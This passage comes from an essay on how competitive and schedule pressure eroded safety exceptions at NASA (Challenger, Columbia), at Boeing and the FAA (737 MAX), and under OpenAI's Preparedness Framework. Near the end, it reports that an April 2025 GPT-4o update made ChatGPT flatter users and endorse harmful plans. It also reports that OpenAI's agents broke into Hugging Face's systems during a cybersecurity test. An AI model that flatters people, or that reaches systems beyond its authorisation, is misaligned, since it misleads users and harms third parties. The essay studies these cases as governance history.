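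The evidence about the night before the launch is more ambiguous. Mulloy acknowledged that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He said he was objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. That may have been a sincere technical objection, but he was also considering the months of delay the rule would cause.

Thiokol had its own commercial reasons to satisfy NASA. It had won the booster contract in 1973 against three competitors, mainly on cost, and NASA valued the contract at $800 million. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". The sequence of events supports this, since the managers changed their advice within about an hour of NASA's criticism, without new flight data. However, Mason testified that the criticism made little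 difference to him, and he and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the engineering. Nobody mentioned losing the contract in the testimony that the Commission quoted about the private discussion.

The clearest reference to a competing supplier came six months earlier, when Boisjoly cited competition as a reason to fix the seal. In a July 1985 memo, he predicted that without a timely solution, either NASA might give the contract to a competitor or a flight might fail. A supplier can lose a customer by refusing a launch or by selling a dangerous product. Refusing would have displeased NASA that night, whereas the risk of losing the contract over a bad seal was more distant.

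The shuttle also competed with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites. NASA generally agreed when customers asked to change launch dates, and it never charged the penalties it was entitled to. One such request, for the Westar satellite, altered the payloads of four flights, including Challenger's last. This is evidence of commercial pressure on the schedule, but not that competition with Ariane influenced the decision about the O-rings. The Commission put more weight on the lack of an alternative within the United States. Its recommendation, reproduced in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, said that relying on the shuttle as the country's principal launcher had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often. A launch provider with no domestic substitute can therefore face the same kind of pressure as one with many rivals, because every customer is waiting for the same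 vehicle.

### Did managers knowingly trade safety for schedule?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. In NASA's usage, a waiver was a formal procedure for accepting a risk. Vaughan described a process she called normalisation of deviance. Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for, analyse it, and judge it acceptable within some margin. When the shuttle returns safely, that amount of damage becomes part of normal experience, and they compare the next case with it instead of with the original design. The standard of safety can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. In Vaughan's account, schedule and cost shaped what people took for granted as reasonable, and divisions between offices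 kept anyone from seeing the whole pattern.

The alternative view is that managers understood the danger and flew anyway to protect the schedule. *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, summarises the Commission as concluding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Much of the dispute is over whether they knew or only should have known, since a manager who only should have known may have failed through poor analysis, without trading safety for the schedule.

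Much of the testimony favours Vaughan, particularly for the years before 1985. The engineers who later objected had themselves accepted flights with damaged rings. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying "under normal circumstances", within the range of temperatures already experienced. In his memo of 31 July 1985, he wrote that people had "mistakenly accepted" a position of flying "without fear of failure", which is close to Vaughan's description of a shared error. Hardy's refusal to launch against Thiokol's advice also suggests that he was not determined to fly whatever the risk.

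Her claim that nobody knowingly broke a rule is harder to defend for 1985. Marshall did not report the launch constraint to Level II, though NASA's procedure required it. Marshall may not have known of the requirement, because NASA had scattered its reporting rules over many documents and in 1983 had cut back what Level III had to report. The request that a contractor close a problem its engineers were still trying to solve is harder to excuse. Engineers had also given explicit warnings by then. Boisjoly wrote in July that a failure in a field joint would mean loss of life, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!"

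Mulloy and Thiokol's managers probably did not expect Challenger to fail. Normalisation explains why they thought the risk was small, but it explains less well why they kept bad news within Marshall and asked the engineers for proof of danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the program's reasoning to Russian roulette because each safe flight became an argument for lowering the standard a little. A manager under pressure to fly has an incentive to accept that argument.

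### Columbia and the proposal for an independent authority

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had broken open the edge of its left wing. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the orbiter, but foam had come off on most flights, and managers had come to treat the foam loss mainly as a maintenance problem. They were also working to a fixed February 2004 deadline for completing a stage of the International Space Station.

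By the time of the accident, NASA had accumulated waivers for more than 3,000 of some 4,200 items rated Criticality 1 or 1R, and it had not reviewed over a third of those waivers in ten years. An old waiver may still be sound, but no one can know without reviewing it, because the reasons for it depend on test results, manufacturing methods and flight experience, all of which can change.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for all technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.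 Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have both imposed the O-ring constraint and waived it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident managers and a safety culture that was "straining to hold together". It had expected a vigorous safety organisation, because the Rogers Commission had already criticised NASA's "silent safety program" in 1986. According to Warwick, NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. Safety staff who depend on the program's budget are poorly placed to resist such cuts.

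### What NASA built

NASA at first made its chief engineer the single technical authority, then spread the role across its field centres in 2006. It now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. They approve waivers of the technical requirements they own, while programs keep control of their own objectives, budgets and schedules. Programs do not fund the authorities, who report through the field centres and the heads of their disciplines instead of through the program manager. The two lines of command meet near the top of the agency. This arrangement is less independent than the one the Board proposed, because centre directors oversee the engineers and also have an interest in winning and keeping programs.

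When a decision leaves people exposed to danger, NASA's rules require the technical authorities to agree that the risk is acceptable, the program manager to formally accept it, and a representative of those exposed, such as the astronauts, to consent.

Staff who disagree with a decision can support it despite their reservations or lodge a formal dissent. In a dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their differing recommendations, and present them jointly to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the administrator, NASA's head. At Thiokol, by contrast, Boisjoly's objection could reach senior NASA managers only if his own managers chose to pass it on. But the current process has a large exception, which lets work proceed "at risk" during the appeal if the program manager thinks this is best for the program and the next technical authority knows.

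NASA's administrator can also overrule dissenters, as Michael Griffin did in 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. Griffin decided to fly, partly because a delay would leave less time for the remaining flights before the shuttle's planned retirement. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the orbiter. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight is little evidence that Griffin was right. The schedule still influenced the decision, but this time the objections reached the person making it, who overruled them openly and gave his reasons.

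NASA later paid two competing suppliers, Boeing and SpaceX, to develop capsules for astronauts so that it would not depend on one company. Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew to the space station in June 2024, but several thrusters failed and helium leaked. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring the two astronauts home. NASA decided in August to return it empty, and the astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

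When NASA published its investigation of the Starliner flight in February 2026, it classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had let its goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions. This pressure came from NASA's own wish, as the customer, to keep a competitor in the market, and twenty years of technical authority had not removed it. However, the same policy had given NASA another way to bring the crew home, so it could refuse to use Starliner without stranding them.

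## The Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator granted the exceptions

NASA granted its own waivers, but an aircraft maker has to ask a government regulator for them. The regulator has no aircraft to sell, so it should find it easier to refuse. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 without requiring it to meet every current design rule. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

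Much of this section draws on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), for which staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements therefore call for more caution than the Boeing documents it quotes.

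### A rival aircraft and a promise about training

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft business told employees he doubted Boeing would put new engines on the 737. He preferred to design a new small aircraft for the end of the decade.

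American Airlines had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years. In the spring of 2011, its chief executive reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. In July, American ordered 260 Airbus planes and committed to 100 existing 737s and 100 of a re-engined model that Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing launched that model, the MAX, in August. One industry analyst estimated that re-engining the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for developing a new aircraft.

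Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous generation, the 737 NG, to move to the MAX without simulator training. The decision was the FAA's, but Boeing made this a design objective. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so it stood to receive between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, later estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have taken roughly 7% to 8% of that.

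### How an old design avoids new rules

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, it can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. Under the "changed product rule", a significantly changed aircraft must meet the regulations in force when the manufacturer applies, at least in the areas the change affects. The manufacturer can propose an exception if the change does not affect an area, or if meeting the newer rule would add little to safety or be impractical. An FAA engineer must then review the evidence and make a finding.

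Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the 737 NG. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change to the product as a whole, so the current regulations applied unless Boeing obtained exceptions.

There are sound reasons for such a rule. Pilots may fly an old 737 and a new one on the same day, and different controls or warnings could confuse them. Requiring every improvement at once could also discourage manufacturers from making any. But the argument for keeping the old controls and warnings grows stronger with every aircraft sold, however far the design falls behind newer safety standards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities that the FAA convened after the crashes, found no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support those standards.

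### The exception for crew alerts

Since 1982 most newly designed airliners have had a central system that shows pilots which faults have occurred and helps them decide which to deal with first. Boeing calls its version EICAS, for engine indicating and crew alerting system. The 737 did not have such a system. Boeing staff acknowledged in a June 2012 presentation that the aircraft's existing alerts would not comply with the latest regulation, and that a compliant design would resemble the system on the newer 787.

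They warned that compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. They planned to argue that it was impractical because its cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety. The MAX program would need help from finance staff on "how to structure our cost story" and support from the Boeing employees who represented the FAA.

In June 2013 Boeing asked the FAA for exceptions from five paragraphs of the alerting rule. The requirements it avoided included that urgent alerts reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and that the system prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. In February 2014 the FAA noted that it and Boeing might disagree about the reasons for some exceptions, but it eventually accepted that installing EICAS would be impractical and too expensive. The 737 remained Boeing's only airliner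 family without it.

Comparing cost with safety is a reasonable way to judge an exception, since money spent on a trivial improvement could do more good elsewhere. But the applicant supplies most of the figures and can also influence the costs. Boeing told the FAA that EICAS would greatly affect the training needed to move between 737s. That was a real burden for airlines, but Boeing had also promised to spare Southwest that expense. If a regulator counts the cost of breaking a sales promise, a company can strengthen its case for an exception by promising customers more.

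### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has long delegated part of its certification work to manufacturers, and in 2005 it expanded their role. On the FAA's behalf, Boeing employees called Authorized Representatives check whether a design complies with the regulations. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do all this work itself, but they are judging their own employer's design.

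The FAA knew about this conflict before it certified the MAX. Boeing paid $12 million in a December 2015 settlement with the FAA over many quality problems across its aircraft. As part of that settlement, the FAA required Boeing to agree that the two most senior people in its delegation program "will not advocate" for the company.

The House Committee documented four instances in which representatives on the MAX program failed to represent the FAA's interests. Three concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted higher and farther forward, made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions.

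- In June 2013 a representative agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's minutes warned that calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".
- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. At least four representatives knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
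- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Colleagues discounted them, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

The fourth instance involved a warning light that did not work on most of the fleet. The committee acknowledged that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules. That makes them harder to prevent through enforcement, because a representative could follow the rules and still not tell the FAA the most important facts.

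Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The research organisation MITRE separately surveyed the FAA's own safety staff. According to a draft from February 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, 43% thought the FAA delegated too much to industry, and 34% named fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report problems. Many also thought their senior leaders were too concerned with the business results of the companies the FAA regulated.

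Both surveys recorded perceptions, and neither counted decisions that pressure had changed. The crashes and the publicity after them may also have affected the FAA staff's answers. Boeing's survey is better evidence in this respect, because its representatives reported pressure two years before the first crash.

### Managers who overruled specialists

According to the House Committee, several career FAA officials documented cases in which FAA managers, at Boeing's urging, overruled technical specialists who had found certain designs potentially unsafe and in violation of FAA regulations. The committee's example from outside the MAX program was a lightning protection feature on the 787.

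A manager may have good reasons to overrule a specialist who is too cautious about a risk. Overruling a finding that a design breaks a regulation is harder to justify, because the changed product rule already allows exceptions. An exception records that the aircraft does not meet a current standard and why the regulator allowed it. If a manager instead declares the design compliant, the official record shows no departure from the standard.

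### Which decisions bore on the crashes

Faulty readings from one angle-of-attack sensor set off MCAS in both accidents. Each MAX had two of these sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but Boeing had designed MCAS to act on only one. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The central failure was that Boeing and the FAA had not treated MCAS as a safety-critical system. This failure did not involve an exception, because nobody had asked the FAA to waive a rule against relying on a single sensor.

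The alerting exception is less directly connected to the crashes. The House Committee reported that some experts thought EICAS might have reduced the pilots' confusion. MITRE concluded in a separate study for the FAA that the exception contributed to both crashes and influenced Boeing to suppress information about MCAS, according to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques*.

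MCAS also malfunctioned on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The plane landed safely, which suggests that a quicker diagnosis could have mattered on the next flight. Better alerts might have helped that crew reach the same answer, but they might not have been enough, since Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

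In March 2016 Boeing managers gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Either way, the FAA had based its decision on an outdated design.

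The broken warning light, the AOA Disagree alert, should have alerted pilots when the two sensors gave different readings. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that more than 80% of MAX aircraft lacked a working alert. One of its representatives agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash. The FAA said that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work once it was part of the approved design. Postponing the repair was therefore a tolerated breach. A working alert might have given the crews a clue, but it would not have stopped MCAS.

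The dispute over lightning protection had no bearing on either crash. It is evidence about how FAA managers treated their specialists.

### The replies from Boeing and the FAA

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. Boeing said it had found no record of giving the FAA the documents that mentioned the simulator test result, and that it had not been required to share them. It blamed a supplier's software for the broken alert, although Boeing had tested and approved that software in 2015.

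The House Committee answered that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault. Compliance is also a weak defence here because an aircraft with an approved exception is compliant by definition.

A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation gave a stronger reply. It asked experts whether applying for a new certificate would have made the MAX safer, and reported that they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had spared the aircraft many modern requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a middle position. It found that the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the process worked for individual changes but did not adequately examine their combined effect or how pilots would cope with it. The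 special committee also recommended more attention to combined effects, so the two panels disagreed more about the value of a new certificate than about the remedy.

### The 2020 Act and its extension

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026), the act requires manufacturers to document their safety assessments more fully and evaluate how pilots will behave. It also requires the FAA to approve new representatives individually and bars a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with their work.

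The Act also barred the FAA from certifying aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system after 27 December 2022. Boeing had two versions of the MAX awaiting certification, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10, and did not expect to finish the MAX 10 in time. In July 2022 its chief executive, David Calhoun, said that Boeing might scrap the MAX 10 if the aircraft had to meet the requirement, according to Trends MENA's *US Congress gives Boeing a reprieve on 737 Max cockpit changes*.

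Congress agreed that December to waive the deadline as part of a $1.7 trillion spending bill. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 could have the same kind of alerts as the MAX 8 and MAX 9 already in service, according to Claims Journal's *Lawmakers Back Key Boeing 737 MAX Certification Deadline Waiver* (2022). Victims' families had opposed the change. Michael Stumo, whose daughter died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, said Congress had acted "without hearings, without data, without scrutiny", according to The Columbian's *Congress clears FAA to certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 unchanged*.

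Two technical experts critical of Boeing had proposed an upgrade that would cost the company at least $1 billion. Spread over the 1,555 MAX 10s on order in October 2026, $1 billion is about $640,000 per aircraft, a small fraction of Moody's estimate of the profit on a MAX. That amount alone would not obviously have made the aircraft unprofitable. This does not prove that Boeing was bluffing, because $1 billion was the minimum cost and further delay would have lost it sales.

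Congress attached a compensating control to the extension, proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell. Every MAX must have an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Starting one year after the MAX 10 is certified, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to a MAX without them, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops*. Starting three years after that certification, nobody may operate a MAX without them, according to the text quoted by AirInsight. The 2020 deadline did not apply to MAX aircraft already in service, so enforcing it strictly would have given two new models better alerts and left the existing fleet unchanged. The extension will improve them all. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much of EICAS's benefit the two additions provide.

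The FAA has also granted narrower exemptions with end dates. Jacobsen (2024), a former FAA engineer, told the Senate that Boeing had until March 2027 to fix two other MAX components that were vulnerable to lightning and strong radio fields. With an end date, the company must at least either make the repair or ask for another exemption.

### Certification in 2025 and 2026

After the second crash, the FAA took over the final inspection of each new MAX. In September 2025 it returned part of that work to Boeing, whose inspectors would issue airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks with the FAA's. The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reported that the FAA said this would free its inspectors to examine the production line. Earlier that month the FAA had sought $3.1 million in fines from Boeing over alleged violations, some related to a panel that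 blew out of a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024.

The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. The agency says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and human factors (FAA, 2026), which suggests that it relied less on Boeing's representatives in those areas. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. That was the first airliner certified under the full 2020 Act, though with the alerting exception that Congress had added. The one-year and three-year deadlines therefore fall in October 2027 and October 2029.

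A fault in the MAX's navigation software, disclosed in September, had threatened another delay. The FAA decided the fault was not a safety concern and did not make Boeing fix it before certification, according to Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026). By then the years of delay had helped Airbus take a larger share of the market for big single-aisle jets. The FAA may well have been right about the software, and it has shown since 2019 that it can hold up an aircraft for years while a competitor gains.

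Outside approval does not remove competitive pressure, because a government may want the company to succeed. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, presented the MAX 10's certification at a Boeing factory and called it a major win for American manufacturing, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Boeing had put more direct pressure on Congress in 2022 by threatening to cancel an aircraft. NASA's technical authorities are independent of the programs they check but belong to an agency that wants its missions to fly. Outside auditors of AI developers could be in a similar position if they depend on the developers for work.

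A regulator in another country may have different interests. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. An authority with no stake in Boeing's sales could act on the danger without weighing the cost to Boeing. Acting sooner does not prove better judgement, however, and Europe, as the home of Airbus, had less to lose from grounding a Boeing.

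## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where company leaders decide on advice

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, decides for itself whether a new model is safe enough to release, whereas Boeing could not deliver a 737 MAX until the FAA had certified it. OpenAI makes this decision under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that it wrote and can rewrite. The framework deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It covers three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

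OpenAI set two thresholds for each kind of risk. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert design a novel weapon. It needs adequate safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

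### The version in force

The second and apparently latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The next month OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave no date. Two weeks later, the link to the framework in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still led to the April 2025 version. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new training requirements. On 29 October it revised a different policy, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

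OpenAI has therefore changed its practice before changing its rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and another before public release. These requirements are stricter than those in the framework, but they are also easier to drop, whereas OpenAI's safety advisers must first review any proposed change to the framework.

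In May 2026, OpenAI published an overlapping document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It also requires the company to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would make those reasons invalid. The second requirement would have helped NASA, where nobody had looked at many of the old shuttle waivers for a decade.

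### Who advises and who decides

A decision to release a model passes through three bodies. The first is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's safety leaders. Staff test the model and send the group a report on its capabilities. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a report on the safeguards, including how well they work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

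OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, then decides. Leaders can accept or reject the advice, or decide without asking for it. OpenAI adds that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leaders also appoint the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions. It can review them and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. Reversing a release is more useful than reversing a shuttle launch decision after liftoff would have been, because OpenAI runs its main models on its own computers and can withdraw them. But withdrawal may come too late to prevent the harms the framework covers, since an attacker might need only a few days with the model.

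The arrangement gives the advisers less power than NASA's technical authorities, who own their requirements and must approve any waiver. An OpenAI leader who releases a model against the advisers' recommendation overrides them without breaking any rule, because they have only a right to be heard. Outsiders might not learn of the override, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for a major release and to record the recommendation internally, but not to publish the recommendation. Employees can request a summary of it, which gives some protection, and can report suspected violations.

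Leaving the final decision with the chief executive is defensible. An advisory group isn't responsible for the benefits of a release and may become too cautious if nobody can overrule it. A chief executive can also weigh considerations outside the group's remit. But the framework therefore gives the decision to the person who feels commercial pressure, such as a competitor's launch date, most directly.

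### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) divided powers in nearly the same way. Leaders made the decisions, with or without the advisory group, and the board could reverse them. But the board was to receive documentation without having to ask for it. The 2025 version gives the board's committee "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports, so oversight depends more on whether the committee knows what to ask about.

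OpenAI changed the limits themselves much more. The 2023 version rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi welcomed having separate thresholds for release and for further training.

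The 2025 version stopped rating a model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI had produced that rating by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, a method it now called flawed. The criticism is reasonable, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on such a test even if a determined user could get round the refusals. Leaders and advisers now have to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework gives examples of evidence for this but sets no required level of success. In the terms used for the haulage firm, this is a change of measure, and it leaves more room for judgement when a release is waiting.

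ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version clearer and better structured, and praised it for addressing the danger that a model might act against its developers while in use inside the company. But the same review objected that the passages on safeguards generally left out how confident OpenAI had to be in them, so that the text "isn't much of a commitment".

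OpenAI also removed persuasion from its tracked risks, saying that it did not meet the definition of severe harm. It planned to deal with political manipulation through its other policies and by investigating misuse.

### Relaxing safeguards because of a rival

The 2025 version introduced a competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions:

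1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

On paper, the clause is justified by risk. Once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere without protection, an attacker whom OpenAI turns away can use the other model, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. The clause does not let OpenAI cite lost customers as a justification. It is therefore narrower than Countrywide's practice of matching any product that a competitor offered, and the fourth condition forbids matching the rival completely.

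But that condition permits a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempted attacks and a rival's stop 20%, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 21% and still be more protective. OpenAI would also have to know the rival's rate to tell whether it met the condition, and developers keep many details of their safeguards secret, partly so that attackers cannot study them. OpenAI promises to share information supporting its claim to be more protective, but does not specify with whom.

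The condition has one useful effect if several developers adopt it. Two companies that each had to remain stricter than the other could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because only one can be stricter. Standards could keep falling only if at least one developer had made no such promise.

Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for an outsider to check. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the clause by early December 2026, which is fair evidence that it has not used it, since a secret use would break the framework. Competitors' conduct can also influence an ordinary decision made without using the clause. Under the framework, the advisory group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about other developers' safeguards, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The four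 conditions do not apply to this judgment. The group could therefore approve weaker safeguards because similar models are already on the market, and OpenAI could maintain that it had not adjusted anything.

### A moving baseline

The third condition depends on what OpenAI compares the risk with. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe AI-assisted attack is 1%, and a developer releases a model that raises it by 5%, to 1.05%. The developer's advisers consider this too small to matter. The next release raises the chance to about 1.10%, which the advisers compare with 1.05% and again see as an increase of only 5%. After ten such releases, each approved as a 5% increase, the chance is 1% × 1.05^10, or about 1.63%, which is 63% higher than at the start.

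The releases can come from different companies. If two developers take turns, each can treat the other's latest model as part of the existing risk and truthfully report that it added little. NASA's engineers did something similar when they compared new O-ring damage with damage on earlier flights instead of with the original design.

A fixed baseline would reveal the increase. If the developers could add at most 10% to the original risk in total, the second release would exceed the limit, at 10.25%. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. A model reaches the High level for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so competitors' later models do not raise the baseline. But OpenAI considers the current market when it decides how much protection the model needs.

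The invented figures leave out any reduction in risk. A new model may replace a less safe one, or help defenders repair weaknesses before attackers find them. A developer that relies on such reductions should have to estimate them along with the increases.

### Earlier releases under pressure

The earliest recorded dispute predates the framework. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In June 2024 The New York Times reported, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version in small trials that the board had not reviewed beforehand.

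Approval after a test is a weak check, particularly if the company that wanted the test is also represented on the board. Microsoft had a motive to hurry because it was trying to catch up with Google in search, but the published accounts do not show why it skipped the review. A small trial was less dangerous than a full launch. The main failure was in OpenAI's ability to enforce a joint rule against a partner it depended on for money and computing power.

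The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was an early test of the 2023 framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests into about a week, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before the tests were complete. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that the team had completed the tests but the company was rethinking how it scheduled them.

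If these accounts are right, OpenAI kept the requirement to test but reduced the time available to meet it. This is hard to classify as an exception because the 2023 framework did not specify how long testing should take. The shortened testing is also the clearest sign of competitive pressure in OpenAI's record before 2026, since OpenAI set the deadline around a rival's event. Nobody has shown that longer tests would have changed the decision. OpenAI's published assessment in August 2024 rated the model's risk no higher than medium, which the framework allowed for release.

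In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company's automated tests looked good, and users in a limited trial had liked the new version. The update made ChatGPT excessively flattering and inclined to endorse whatever users told it, including harmful plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts and called the release the wrong decision.

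Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a professional impression that something was wrong but no figures to support it, while the evidence for going ahead was numerical. None of the OpenAI tests that could block a release checked for flattery. OpenAI responded by promising to treat such behavioural problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence for them comes from judgement rather than measurement.

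This case illustrates a weakness of basing decisions on users' approval. Testing whether people prefer a product rewards a model that pleases them, and so does competition for users. The case was not an override under the Preparedness Framework, because flattery falls well short of severe harm.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed sentence

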